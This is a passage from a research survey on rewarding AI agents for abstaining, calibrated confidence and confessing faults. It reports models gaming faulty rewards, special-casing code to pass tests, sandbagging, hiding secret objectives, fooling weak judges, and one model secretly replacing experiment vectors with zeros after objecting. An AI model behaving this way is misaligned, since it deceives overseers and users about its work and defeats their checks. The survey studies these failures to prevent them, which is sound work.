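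They set the reward for abstaining separately for each question. They first ran a version of the agent that never abstains and recorded its success rate p on every training question. The reward for abstaining is then 1 − p^γ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. Answering has the higher expected reward when p is greater than 1 − p^γ. This requires a success rate above 50 per cent when γ = 1 and above about 25 per cent when γ = 0.2. A further correction lowers the reward when the agent abstains more often than these success rates would predict, and raises it when the agent abstains less often.

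| Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |
| By question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| By question, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 73.8% |

With γ = 0.2, the agent's precision (the share of its answers that were right) rose by 10.3 percentage points. Per 1,000 questions, it gave about 157 fewer wrong answers and only 23 fewer right ones. A fixed reward of 0.2 removed about as many wrong answers but also 64 right ones, so adjusting the reward to the question mainly helps the agent keep right answers. The improvement over a fixed reward is fairly small, and Zhang and colleagues tested only one model.

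The row for a fixed reward of 0.8 shows that the agent didn't fully learn the rule. If it had answered only when it was at least 80 per cent likely to be right, at least 80 per cent of its answers would have been right, but only 75 per cent were. Its abstentions may still have been informative. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained a different search agent to abstain, then forced it to answer the questions it had declined, and its accuracy dropped substantially. The paper suggests letting an abstention trigger another round of searching.

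### When abstaining takes over

An agent that says "I don't know" when it does know is also dishonest, and a badly chosen reward can train it to do this on every question. Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model stopped answering altogether when the penalty for a wrong answer was 20. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of searching, a reward of just 0.05 for abstaining led their agent to decline 99.9 per cent of questions.

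In both cases, training failed to find a policy that would have earned much more than always abstaining. With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of success exceeds 5 per cent, and the same agent learned to get 49 per cent of questions right when abstaining earned nothing. The puzzle model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 points under a penalty of 20, compared with zero for always abstaining.

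Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, help explain why penalising wrong answers can lead a model to abstain on every question. Training often reinforces the sampled responses to a question that score above their group's average. If answers are right with probability p, they earn p − (1 − p)λ on average, where λ is the penalty. This is negative when λ is greater than p/(1 − p), so training then favours "I don't know", which earns 0. An update on one question also changes the model's behaviour on others, so it becomes more likely to abstain even on questions it can solve. Once it abstains every time, all the responses get the same reward, so none scores above the average and training has nothing to reinforce.

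They tested this prediction on school maths problems with a model that was right 70 per cent of the time when it answered, which puts the tipping point at a penalty of about 2.3. In a run with a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, it ended up answering at most 3 per cent of the problems. The threshold formula describes what an agent should do on each question, but early in training a small model seems to respond more to its average success rate.

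The run at 3 survived slightly beyond the predicted tipping point. In related experiments, Bottman and Oblomkov found that a model's success rate rises during training, which raises the tipping point. They therefore recommend starting with rewards that make trying worthwhile on average, then making them harsher once the model has improved. They tested this schedule on logic problems where the model could choose between a guaranteed reward and a risky honest answer. The model stayed at least 67 per cent honest in all three runs, while models trained on the harsher reward from the start fell to between 4 and 15 per cent before partly recovering. They did not test the schedule on abstention, but Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they first taught their agent to search and then rewarded it for declining to answer.

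### Who should set the threshold

The right threshold depends on how much a mistake harms the reader. If a false lead wastes nine weeks and a true one saves one week, a lead is worth following only if it is more than 90 per cent likely to be true. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for help with homework. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to work out penalties from real-world harm in every case, and argue that a somewhat arbitrary threshold is acceptable as long as the instructions state it.

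Developers have a reason to set the threshold lower than users would like, because users notice a refusal more easily than a false finding. Users also need different thresholds. A scientist looking for ideas might want every claim with at least a 20 per cent chance of being true, while a regulator might want only those above 99 per cent. An agent that abstains below one fixed threshold can't serve both, which is a reason to reward it for stating a probability instead.

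Models may also abstain more often on some subjects than on others. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method gives a larger reward for declining questions a model usually gets wrong, and that models tend to do worse on minority cultures and less widely used languages. People asking about those subjects would then get "not enough information" more often than other users.

### Whether benchmarks have changed

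At least one prominent benchmark now subtracts points for wrong answers. In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its main score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. Declining to answer loses no points, so this amounts to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a confidence threshold of 50 per cent for answering. At launch, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

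The benchmark also counts towards the company's Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of the index gives 10 per cent of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 per cent to avoiding hallucinations. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. If a model gets half the questions right and declines to answer half of the rest, a further guess raises its combined score on the two measures only when the chance of being right is above about two-thirds. The two measures therefore discourage guessing, but they make up only 15 per cent of the index.

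The most accurate model doesn't always have the lowest hallucination rate. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, at 57 per cent, while a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis. On the later version 1.1, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. A low rate doesn't by itself show good judgement, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

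Kalai and colleagues also want penalties in mainstream tests such as SWE-bench. Artificial Analysis argues that penalties matter most for factual questions, because an attempt that might fail can still be useful in work such as coding a new feature. Research involves both kinds of task. A failed experiment uses some computing time but may be informative, so penalising it would discourage exploration. A false statement in the final report, however, misleads the reader. It therefore makes sense to penalise an agent for false claims in its report but not for failed attempts.

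### Reports with many claims

These experiments all graded one answer at a time, but a research report makes many claims. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a judge could mark a long text wrong if it contains any falsehood, but they consider it more natural to count the errors. The strict rule would discourage agents from submitting good reports. If a report makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, it has only a 36 per cent chance of containing no errors. With a confidence threshold of 75 per cent, the agent would have to withhold the report or cut it to five claims.

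Scoring each claim separately avoids this but rewards padding. With a penalty of 3, a trivial claim held at 99 per cent confidence earns 0.96 points on average, so an agent can raise its score by stating the obvious or by splitting one finding into five claims. To prevent this, the judge can fix the list of questions in advance. For the red-card study, the list might include the size of the difference between the two groups and the number of players without a skin-tone rating. The judge needs to know the answer to every question on the list, and could get the answers by planting a known effect in the data.

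Vague claims are harder to deal with. An agent that isn't sure of an estimate can make a weaker claim, such as that the difference is positive. This is often honest, and under behavioural calibration the agent should give the most useful response that it holds with enough confidence. But if every true claim earns 1 point, vague claims are rewarded too much. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong claim, an exact estimate held at 80 per cent confidence earns 0.2 points on average, while a vague one held at 95 per cent earns 0.8. The exact estimate would have to earn more than 1.75 points when right to have the higher average.

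## Scoring stated confidence with calibration rewards

No single confidence threshold suits both the scientist looking for ideas and the regulator, but if an agent states a probability, each of them can apply their own. The agent then needs a reason to state the probability it believes. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained language models to give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with every answer, and rewarded them by

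C − (q − C)²,

where C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The first term is the usual right-or-wrong reward. The squared difference is the Brier score, a penalty that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

### Why the believed probability earns most

A right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q².

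| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

Stating any q other than p therefore lowers the expected reward by the square of the difference, so the best q is p. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the agent should also give the answer it thinks is most likely. If it is 70 per cent sure of one answer and 20 per cent sure of another, the first earns 0.49 on average and the second 0.04.

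The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means an agent gets its best average score only by stating the probability it believes. Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and C, an agent that was 70 per cent sure would lose 0.42 on average by saying so, but only 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

### Rules that favour wrong answers

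A proper rule can still go wrong when it is combined with a reward for correctness. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With the same 1 point for being correct, an answer held honestly at 0.2 earns

0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8 ≈ −0.30

on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with confidence 0, earns 0. The agent therefore does better to write nonsense and label it as nonsense, unless it is at least 65 per cent sure of a real answer.

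This happens because a calibration penalty is smallest when the outcome is certain, and an agent can always make the outcome certain by deliberately answering wrongly. The reward for correctness has to outweigh the reduction in penalty. Damani and colleagues prove that it is large enough if, at every stated confidence q, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the reward for correctness. Under the Brier score, the excess is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1. Under the logarithmic score, it grows without limit as q approaches 0.

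The Brier score also fails if its weight is too large. If the Brier penalty is doubled, an answer with an honestly stated confidence of p receives an average reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and 50 per cent.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models do learn to exploit these faults. They trained three small models under several rules. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, which has 3 billion parameters, on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions to answer from supplied texts. The researchers removed some of the texts at random, so some questions were much harder than others.

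| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with a double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with a logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

As the theory predicts, accuracy fell most steeply on hard questions. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, both faulty rules drove accuracy to almost zero, even on the easy problems. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. That would be honest on a problem it couldn't solve, but the same model learned to solve between 39 and 53 per cent of these problems when trained on correctness alone. On the original HotpotQA, where it could get about 65 per cent right, accuracy hardly fell. This difference resembles the tipping point that Bottman and Oblomkov found for abstention, where a model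 abstains on every question once its average success rate is too low to make trying worthwhile.

### An average over every threshold

RLCR is closely related to the penalties for wrong answers in the last section. That scheme gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold at t. Multiplying all three rewards by 1 − t gives 1 − t, 0 and −t, and doesn't change the threshold.

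Now suppose that the agent states its confidence q without knowing t, and that its answer counts only if q is above t. Otherwise the judge treats it as an abstention. If every t from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average payment for a right answer is

∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2,

and for a wrong answer it is

−∫₀^q t dt = −q²/2.

These are exactly half the RLCR rewards, as He, He and colleagues (2026) also prove in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. This is another way to see why misstating confidence lowers the agent's average reward. Overstating it makes the answer count at thresholds where answering loses on average, and understating it misses thresholds where answering gains.

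Other weightings of the thresholds give other rules. Averaging the original rewards, without multiplying by 1 − t, gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This rule puts more weight on high thresholds, which matters for claims that are close to certain. An agent that states 99 per cent when it believes 95 per cent is wrong five times as often as it claims, yet it loses only 0.0016 per answer under RLCR, compared with about 0.04 under this rule. Tan and colleagues also tested this rule and proved that it gives no incentive to answer wrongly. Accuracy held up on most of their datasets, but on the easy DeepMath problems it fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

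### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight base model with 7 billion parameters, one on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and the other on 15,000 maths problems. For each HotpotQA question, they removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer. Each version writes out its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and then its confidence.

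To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. This average is called the expected calibration error, and a value of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points. In the table, "ordinary training" means training that rewards only correctness.

| Training and test questions | Accuracy: ordinary, RLCR | Calibration error: base model, ordinary, RLCR |
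|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on HotpotQA | 63.0%, 62.1% | 0.53, 0.37, 0.03 |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 53.9%, 56.2% | 0.40, 0.46, 0.21 |
| Trained and tested on maths | 72.9%, 72.7% | 0.39, 0.26, 0.10 |
| Trained on maths, tested on five other datasets | 52.5%, 50.9% | 0.45, 0.49, 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration on familiar kinds of questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar kinds, ordinary training made calibration worse than in the base model, while RLCR roughly halved the error. The remaining average gap of 21 to 25 points is large. Damani and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may express high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question.

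The ordinary model never learned to state its confidence, so the researchers obtained a number by adding a sentence to the end of its output. A stronger baseline uses a second model trained to predict whether the first one's answers are right. This reduced the error to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on maths, close to RLCR. On other datasets, the best of these predictors had errors of 0.24 and 0.27, against 0.21 and 0.25 for RLCR. RLCR's advantage over this baseline is therefore small, apart from the convenience of needing only one model.

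The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Requiring the ordinary model to write such an analysis lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was 0.09 without one.

### Confidence in each step

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first stated a threshold in each training prompt, but the model's behaviour hardly depended on it. They then asked the model for a confidence instead and averaged the reward over all thresholds, which gives the same formula as RLCR. In later work by He and colleagues, a single model did learn to follow stated thresholds, partly because they removed a rescaling step that had cancelled out the differences between penalties.

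They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on maths problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Its smoothed calibration error was 0.18, compared with 0.56 after ordinary training, and its accuracy was 40 per cent, compared with 36 per cent. A right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 90 per cent of the time. The figure was 71 per cent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which only received a prompt asking for its confidence, though GPT-5 solved far more of the problems and had a slightly lower calibration error.

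The model did much worse on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. Training on maths cut its calibration error there from 0.82 to 0.46, but it got only 6 per cent of the questions right. Stating 6 per cent confidence in every answer would have given an error of almost zero, so the model must still have been far too confident. Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers between subjects and rate their model as comparable to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. Its error was close to Gemini's 0.45 but well above Grok-4's 0.31.

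A second experiment is more relevant to research reports, which make many claims although often only the final result can be checked. The model gave a confidence for every step of a solution, but the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so the step confidences had to be combined into one number. Multiplying ten confidences of 80 per cent gives an overall confidence of 11 per cent. That may suit a wrong solution, but it doesn't show which step is faulty, and every step may look sounder than it is. If the lowest confidence is used instead, the overall figure can be 11 per cent only if the model gives at least one step a confidence of 11 per cent.

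Taking the minimum worked better. With GPT-5 judging the steps, a correct step had higher confidence than an incorrect one 79 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for multiplication and 62 per cent before training. The calibration error for steps was still 0.26.

### Later tests of RLCR

Experiments by Tan and colleagues support the claim that RLCR preserves accuracy. He and colleagues also retrained RLCR on newer Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters to compare it with their own method. They found that its average accuracy was within one point of that of ordinary training. They then scored the answers using rewards of 1 − t and −t at ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9.

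| Model and questions | Average score, ordinary training | Average score, RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, all eight benchmarks | 0.167 | 0.235 |
| 4 billion, SimpleQA | −0.213 | −0.094 |
| 30 billion, all eight benchmarks | 0.195 | 0.236 |
| 30 billion, SimpleQA | −0.309 | −0.311 |

RLCR helped both model sizes overall, but it did not help the larger model on obscure facts. Both models had trained on maths and HotpotQA, so this is further evidence that calibration learned on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

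He and colleagues also noticed that every confidence their RLCR model stated was a multiple of 0.1, although the prompt allowed more decimal places. Training may not have corrected this because rounding to the nearest tenth changes q by at most 0.05, which under the reward formula lowers the expected reward by at most 0.0025. The loss of detail is serious for a regulator who needs to separate claims at 91 per cent from claims at 99 per cent.

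Models that can search still need such training. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.32 for answers based on retrieved documents, with many wrong answers given at more than 80 per cent confidence.

### Claims that resolve late or never

RLCR can't compute a reward until someone knows whether the answer is correct, which may take years for a forecast about a clinical trial. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes rewards for forecasting as sparse and delayed. One response is to train on tens of thousands of questions generated from news reports. The survey cites a model with 14 billion parameters that matched the reported accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated. Nobody has yet tested whether the results for the model trained on news questions carry over to expert tournaments or to trading with real money.

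Many research claims are never resolved. If a reviewer's verdict replaces the truth as C, then by the same derivation the best q is the probability that the reviewer will approve. Suppose a claim has a 40 per cent chance of being true and an 80 per cent chance of approval. Stating 0.8 earns an average reward of 0.64, while stating 0.4 earns 0.48. The agent's confidence would be perfectly calibrated to the reviewer's approval but misleading about whether the claim is true. This is another example of the evaluation simulator described by Friedl and colleagues.

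Rewarding only the claims that get resolved can also distort an agent's stated confidence. Researchers might check half of the false claims in a field, because those look suspicious, but only a tenth of the true ones. Of 100 claims with an 80 per cent chance of being true, they would then check about 8 true ones and 10 false ones. An agent trained on those 18 would learn to state 44 per cent. If the researchers chose claims to check at random, the best confidence to state would again be 80 per cent.

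### Forecasts that change the outcome

Proper scoring rules rest on the assumption that the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Research agents can violate it. For example, if an agent forecasts that a line of research will fail, funders may withdraw and cause the failure.

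Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money, so a higher forecast makes a run more likely. They call a forecast honest if it equals the probability the forecaster assigns to the event once the forecast is public. Their example has three honest forecasts, 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The table applies the Brier score to their formula.

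| Forecast of a run | Probability of a run after the forecast | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecaster scores best by announcing that a run is certain, because the panic makes the outcome easier to predict and so keeps the penalty low. That forecast is inaccurate, and it helps to ruin a bank that would probably have survived a forecast of 10 per cent.

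A much weaker influence can still make honesty suboptimal. Suppose the probability of an event is 70 per cent plus a fifth of the agent's forecast. The only honest forecast is then 87.5 per cent, with an expected penalty of 0.109. Forecasting 100 per cent raises the probability to 90 per cent and lowers the expected penalty to 0.100. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there are cases like this, where the only honest forecast doesn't get the best expected score.

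Changing the scoring rule only partly helps. For yes-or-no questions, a designer can construct rules that make the error as small as desired, but accuracy then matters exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model of yes-or-no forecasts that includes audits.

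Changing the training is more promising. In one scheme that Oesterheld and colleagues analyse, developers record the outcomes that followed the current forecasts, train the model to match those fixed outcomes, and repeat. Under suitable conditions, the forecasts converge on an honest one. The model is never rewarded for influencing an outcome, as it would be under reinforcement learning on live forecasts. RLCR as published avoids the problem because its training questions already had answers that no forecast could change. Developers can also ask for conditional forecasts, such as the probability that a trial succeeds if it receives full funding, which doesn't depend on whether the forecast persuades the funder.

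### Choosing easy questions

The proof that RLCR favours honesty assumes the question is fixed, but research agents often choose what to investigate and what to claim. An honest answer has an expected reward of p², where p is the agent's confidence in it. That is 0.98 for a claim held at 99 per cent confidence and 0.36 for one held at 60 per cent. An agent that picks its own questions therefore gets the most reward by picking those it can already answer. It can also lengthen a report with more claims without lowering its expected total reward, because p² is never negative.

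Very easy or very hard questions can just as easily make calibration error misleadingly low. An agent that is nearly always wrong can be almost perfectly calibrated if it reports very low confidence in every answer. Wu and colleagues point out that judging one's own answers is hardest when about half of them are right, which makes it harder to compare models of different ability.

One safeguard is to compare the agent's Brier penalty with that of a forecaster who gives every claim the same probability, equal to the share of claims that turn out to be true. If 90 per cent of the claims are true, this forecaster's penalty is 0.09, so an agent with a penalty of 0.08 is only slightly better. If half are true, the forecaster's penalty is 0.25, and an agent with a penalty of 0.08 is much better.

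Calibration scoring doesn't change which questions the agent is rewarded for investigating, so someone else still has to choose the questions and decide how precise the answers must be. Without a required level of precision, a vague claim scores higher than an exact one that the agent holds less confidently, as also happens with penalties for wrong answers.

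## A separate reward for admitting faults

Readers can use a well-calibrated confidence to judge how far to trust a result, but it doesn't show that the agent fitted eleven other models first. If the agent's reward depends on the paper, admitting this will probably lower that reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) proposes rewarding the admission separately. After its main answer, the model writes a second report, called a confession, on whether it followed its instructions and where it took shortcuts. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer.

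### How training scores a confession

Once the model has answered, a system message asks it for the report, which has three parts:

- every instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have met, including implicit ones;
- an analysis of whether the answer met each of them;
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model scores the report on whether the list is complete, the analysis is accurate and the uncertainties are covered. It has no ground truth about whether the model complied, so it has to rely on the evidence in the report.

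In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter from a chef, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model can't easily count words, so it writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the real length, which can fool a careless judge. In its confession, the model lists the word counts as a requirement it failed to meet.

If admitting a fault lowered the reward for the main answer, the model would have a reason to deny the fault. If the confession's reward also reinforced the main answer, training could favour answers with faults that are easy to admit. OpenAI therefore applies the confession's reward only to the confession.

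### When admitting a fault pays best

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the method to an anonymous tip line where offenders collect a reward for turning themselves in and keep what they gained. They imagine a programming task on which a model has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the judge, so cheating has the higher expected reward. In the confession, denying the cheating might again fool the judge half the time, but the model can instead admit the cheating and show exactly how its code tricked the tests. If that convinces the judge more than half the time, admitting it has the higher expected reward, even though the judge is easy to fool.

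The judge therefore only has to accept true admissions more often than false denials, even if it misses most of the false denials. Suppose a report earns 1 point if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of true admissions.

| Situation | Average reward for admitting | Average reward for denying |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious fault: the judge accepts 50% of false denials | 0.90 | 0.50 |
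| Well-hidden fault: the judge accepts 98% of false denials | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| No fault: the judge accepts 30% of false admissions and 98% of true denials | 0.30 | 0.98 |

For the obvious fault, admission earns the most reward only because the rewards are separate. If admitting the fault also lowered the main-task reward by half a point, admission would earn 0.40 overall, less than denial. For the well-hidden fault, denial earns more even with separate rewards, because the judge rejects a true admission more often than it catches a false denial. The agent then maximizes its reward by reporting what the judge will believe, like the evaluation simulator that Friedl and colleagues describe.

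A larger reward for admissions can correct this. If an accepted admission earned 1.5 points, admitting the well-hidden fault would earn 1.35 on average. At 4 points, however, confessing to a nonexistent fault would earn 1.2 on average, more than an honest denial. With these numbers, honesty earns the most in all three situations only if an accepted admission is worth between about 1.09 and 3.27 points.

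Training could produce false confessions even within that range. Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar effect when they trained two models to review code. A model earned a reward for calling a program buggy if it gave an input on which the program failed, and a fixed reward for calling a program correct, whether or not it was. When the average reward for reporting a real bug was three times the reward for saying "correct", the models recognised only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs. False bug reports earned nothing, but training on the buggy programs had made the models more likely to call correct programs buggy too. The experiment didn't involve confessions, but a generous reward for admitting faults could also lead models to report faults that don't exist.

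### What OpenAI's experiments found

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess its faults, then tested it in unfamiliar situations designed to provoke scheming, hacking, instruction violations and hallucinations. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. That percentage is based on all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If it had broken them in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have left 22 per cent of its faults unconfessed. OpenAI says that for almost all the unconfessed faults, the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

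Another experiment used a weak judge. The tasks set word counts for each sentence, as in the chef's letter, and a model that was bad at counting judged both the answers and the confessions. During training, the main answers fooled this judge more often, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the trained model admitted nearly every failure. Barak and colleagues explain that the weak judge can verify a wrong word count once the confession points it out, even if it wouldn't have found the error itself.

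This is good evidence that a judge can be easy to fool on a task and still reward honest confessions about it. It doesn't show how much the confession reward contributed, because the researchers didn't repeat the run without it. The case is also favourable because anyone can check the number of words in a sentence.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had done nothing wrong, training made little difference, because even the untrained model rarely claimed to have misbehaved. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to list the behaviour as a failure instead of saying it was unsure. Confessions got worse on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly because a high score would prevent its deployment. In most of these failed confessions, the model admitted to giving wrong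 answers but not to its reason for giving them.

The improvement may reflect thoroughness more than honesty. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its main answer, but they weren't designed to make it lie in the confession. The researchers found no deliberate omissions even before training. A more thorough confession is useful to a reader, but the result provides little evidence about models that deliberately hide information.

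The main answers did not improve either. OpenAI describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it, and in the experiment with the weak judge, the model's answers became more deceptive as its confessions became more honest.

### Models with something to hide

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested a related method on models under pressure to conceal their objectives. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, followed by a question about whether the answer was true. In every example, the reply to the second question was honest. They then gave the model an objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep the objective secret.

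Before the fine-tuning, the model never admitted to having a secret objective. Afterwards it nearly always did, and it falsely claimed to have one at most 1 per cent of the time. But it pursued the secret objective as successfully as before.

This is stronger evidence of honesty than OpenAI's, because the untrained model did lie. However, the secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat it. A research agent that drops an inconvenient run may have no written objective to repeat. The method also trained the model to give wrong answers to half the examples, a drawback that confession training avoids.

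### One network for both tasks

The same parameters produce the answer and the confession, even though the two are rewarded separately. Barak and colleagues point out that this lets the model draw on the internal activity behind its answer while it confesses, including reasoning it never wrote down. The disadvantage is that habits learned in one task can spread to the other. If training on the main task makes the model generally more deceptive, its confessions may become less honest even though no reward favours lying in them.

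Researchers at Anthropic tried to get a model to stay honest in a marked part of its output even when it lied in the rest. The model lied about the same information in the marked part, and none of their attempts worked better than training the whole model to be more honest. OpenAI's experiment with the weak judge went better, but the fault there was cheating on word counts, a much narrower habit than lying.

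In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) keep answering and reviewing further apart. They train the reviewer as an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that stays switched off while the model writes its answer, so training it can't change the answers. Once switched on, the reviewer can use the main model's internal activity.

Dietz and colleagues tested the adapter on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained this model to exploit invented biases in its reward, such as a preference for mentions of country populations, and to deny doing so. Without the adapter, the model never admitted this. With it, the reviewer flagged 96.6 per cent of the affected answers and wrongly flagged 4.7 per cent of the others. An ordinary Llama model that reviewed the same answers flagged only 46.1 per cent of the affected ones, so the reviewer probably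 used knowledge that the ordinary model lacked. The exact figures may be optimistic because Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported results from the best of several prompts.

### Asking after the work is done

Some current models admit faults readily when asked. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave three Claude models programming tasks with tests that no correct solution could pass, so passing required cheating. The models cheated 55 times, always by adding a special case to their code to fit the faulty test. When asked for a final report on what they had changed and anything the user should know, they disclosed the special case all 55 times. Before being asked, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had mentioned none of their 52 cheats, mostly because they had written no explanation.

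A blank section in a form works less well than a direct question. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs in which a query for essential data had never returned. The model had to answer a question that depended on the missing data and add a record with a section for unresolved matters. In 71 of the records, it stated that nothing was unresolved. When Rocchia asked directly whether any data had failed to come back, the model answered yes for every log.

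In a second run, the record never included the gap if the answer had left it out. Rocchia's model wrote the record together with the answer, while Ghosh and OpenAI asked for the report afterwards. The wording of the request and the tasks also differed, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results. Until someone varies them one at a time, the safest choice is to ask specific questions once the work is finished.

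Anthropic describes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an AI research experiment and secretly replaced the vectors it was supposed to use with zeros. The run appeared successful, and the model disclosed the change only when asked directly to attest to what it had done.

Direct questions don't always get an admission either. According to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations*, a machine-written summary, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that fewer than half of the models it tested admitted to cheating when questioned. The original figure may have been for cases rather than models, but Ghosh's 55 out of 55 would look unusual either way.

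### Faults the model doesn't recognise

An honest confession can include only the faults a model believes it committed, and a model can talk itself out of that belief. *Trilemma* (2026) studied agents that had to choose between being honest, keeping something confidential and completing their task. Twenty agents recognised in their reasoning that a claim was false, then made it anyway. Eighteen of them first argued away their doubts, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. A sincere confession from any of those 12 would not admit that the claim was false.

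Telling the agents to be honest barely reduced the number of false claims, from 30 to 28. But the agents recognised only 12 of the 28 as false before making them, compared with 21 of the 30 without the instruction. Pressure to be honest can apparently lead a model to rationalise instead of correcting itself. A confession reward might have the same effect if it put the model under pressure about evidence the judge could find, so developers would need to check the reasoning as well as the confession.

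Models are also poor at describing their general tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that when models received only an abstract description of a situation, their predictions of their own behaviour had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did, and they understated harmful behaviour. Confessing is easier because the model has its earlier work in front of it. A confession should therefore cover particular runs and numbers, not whether the model tends to report selectively.

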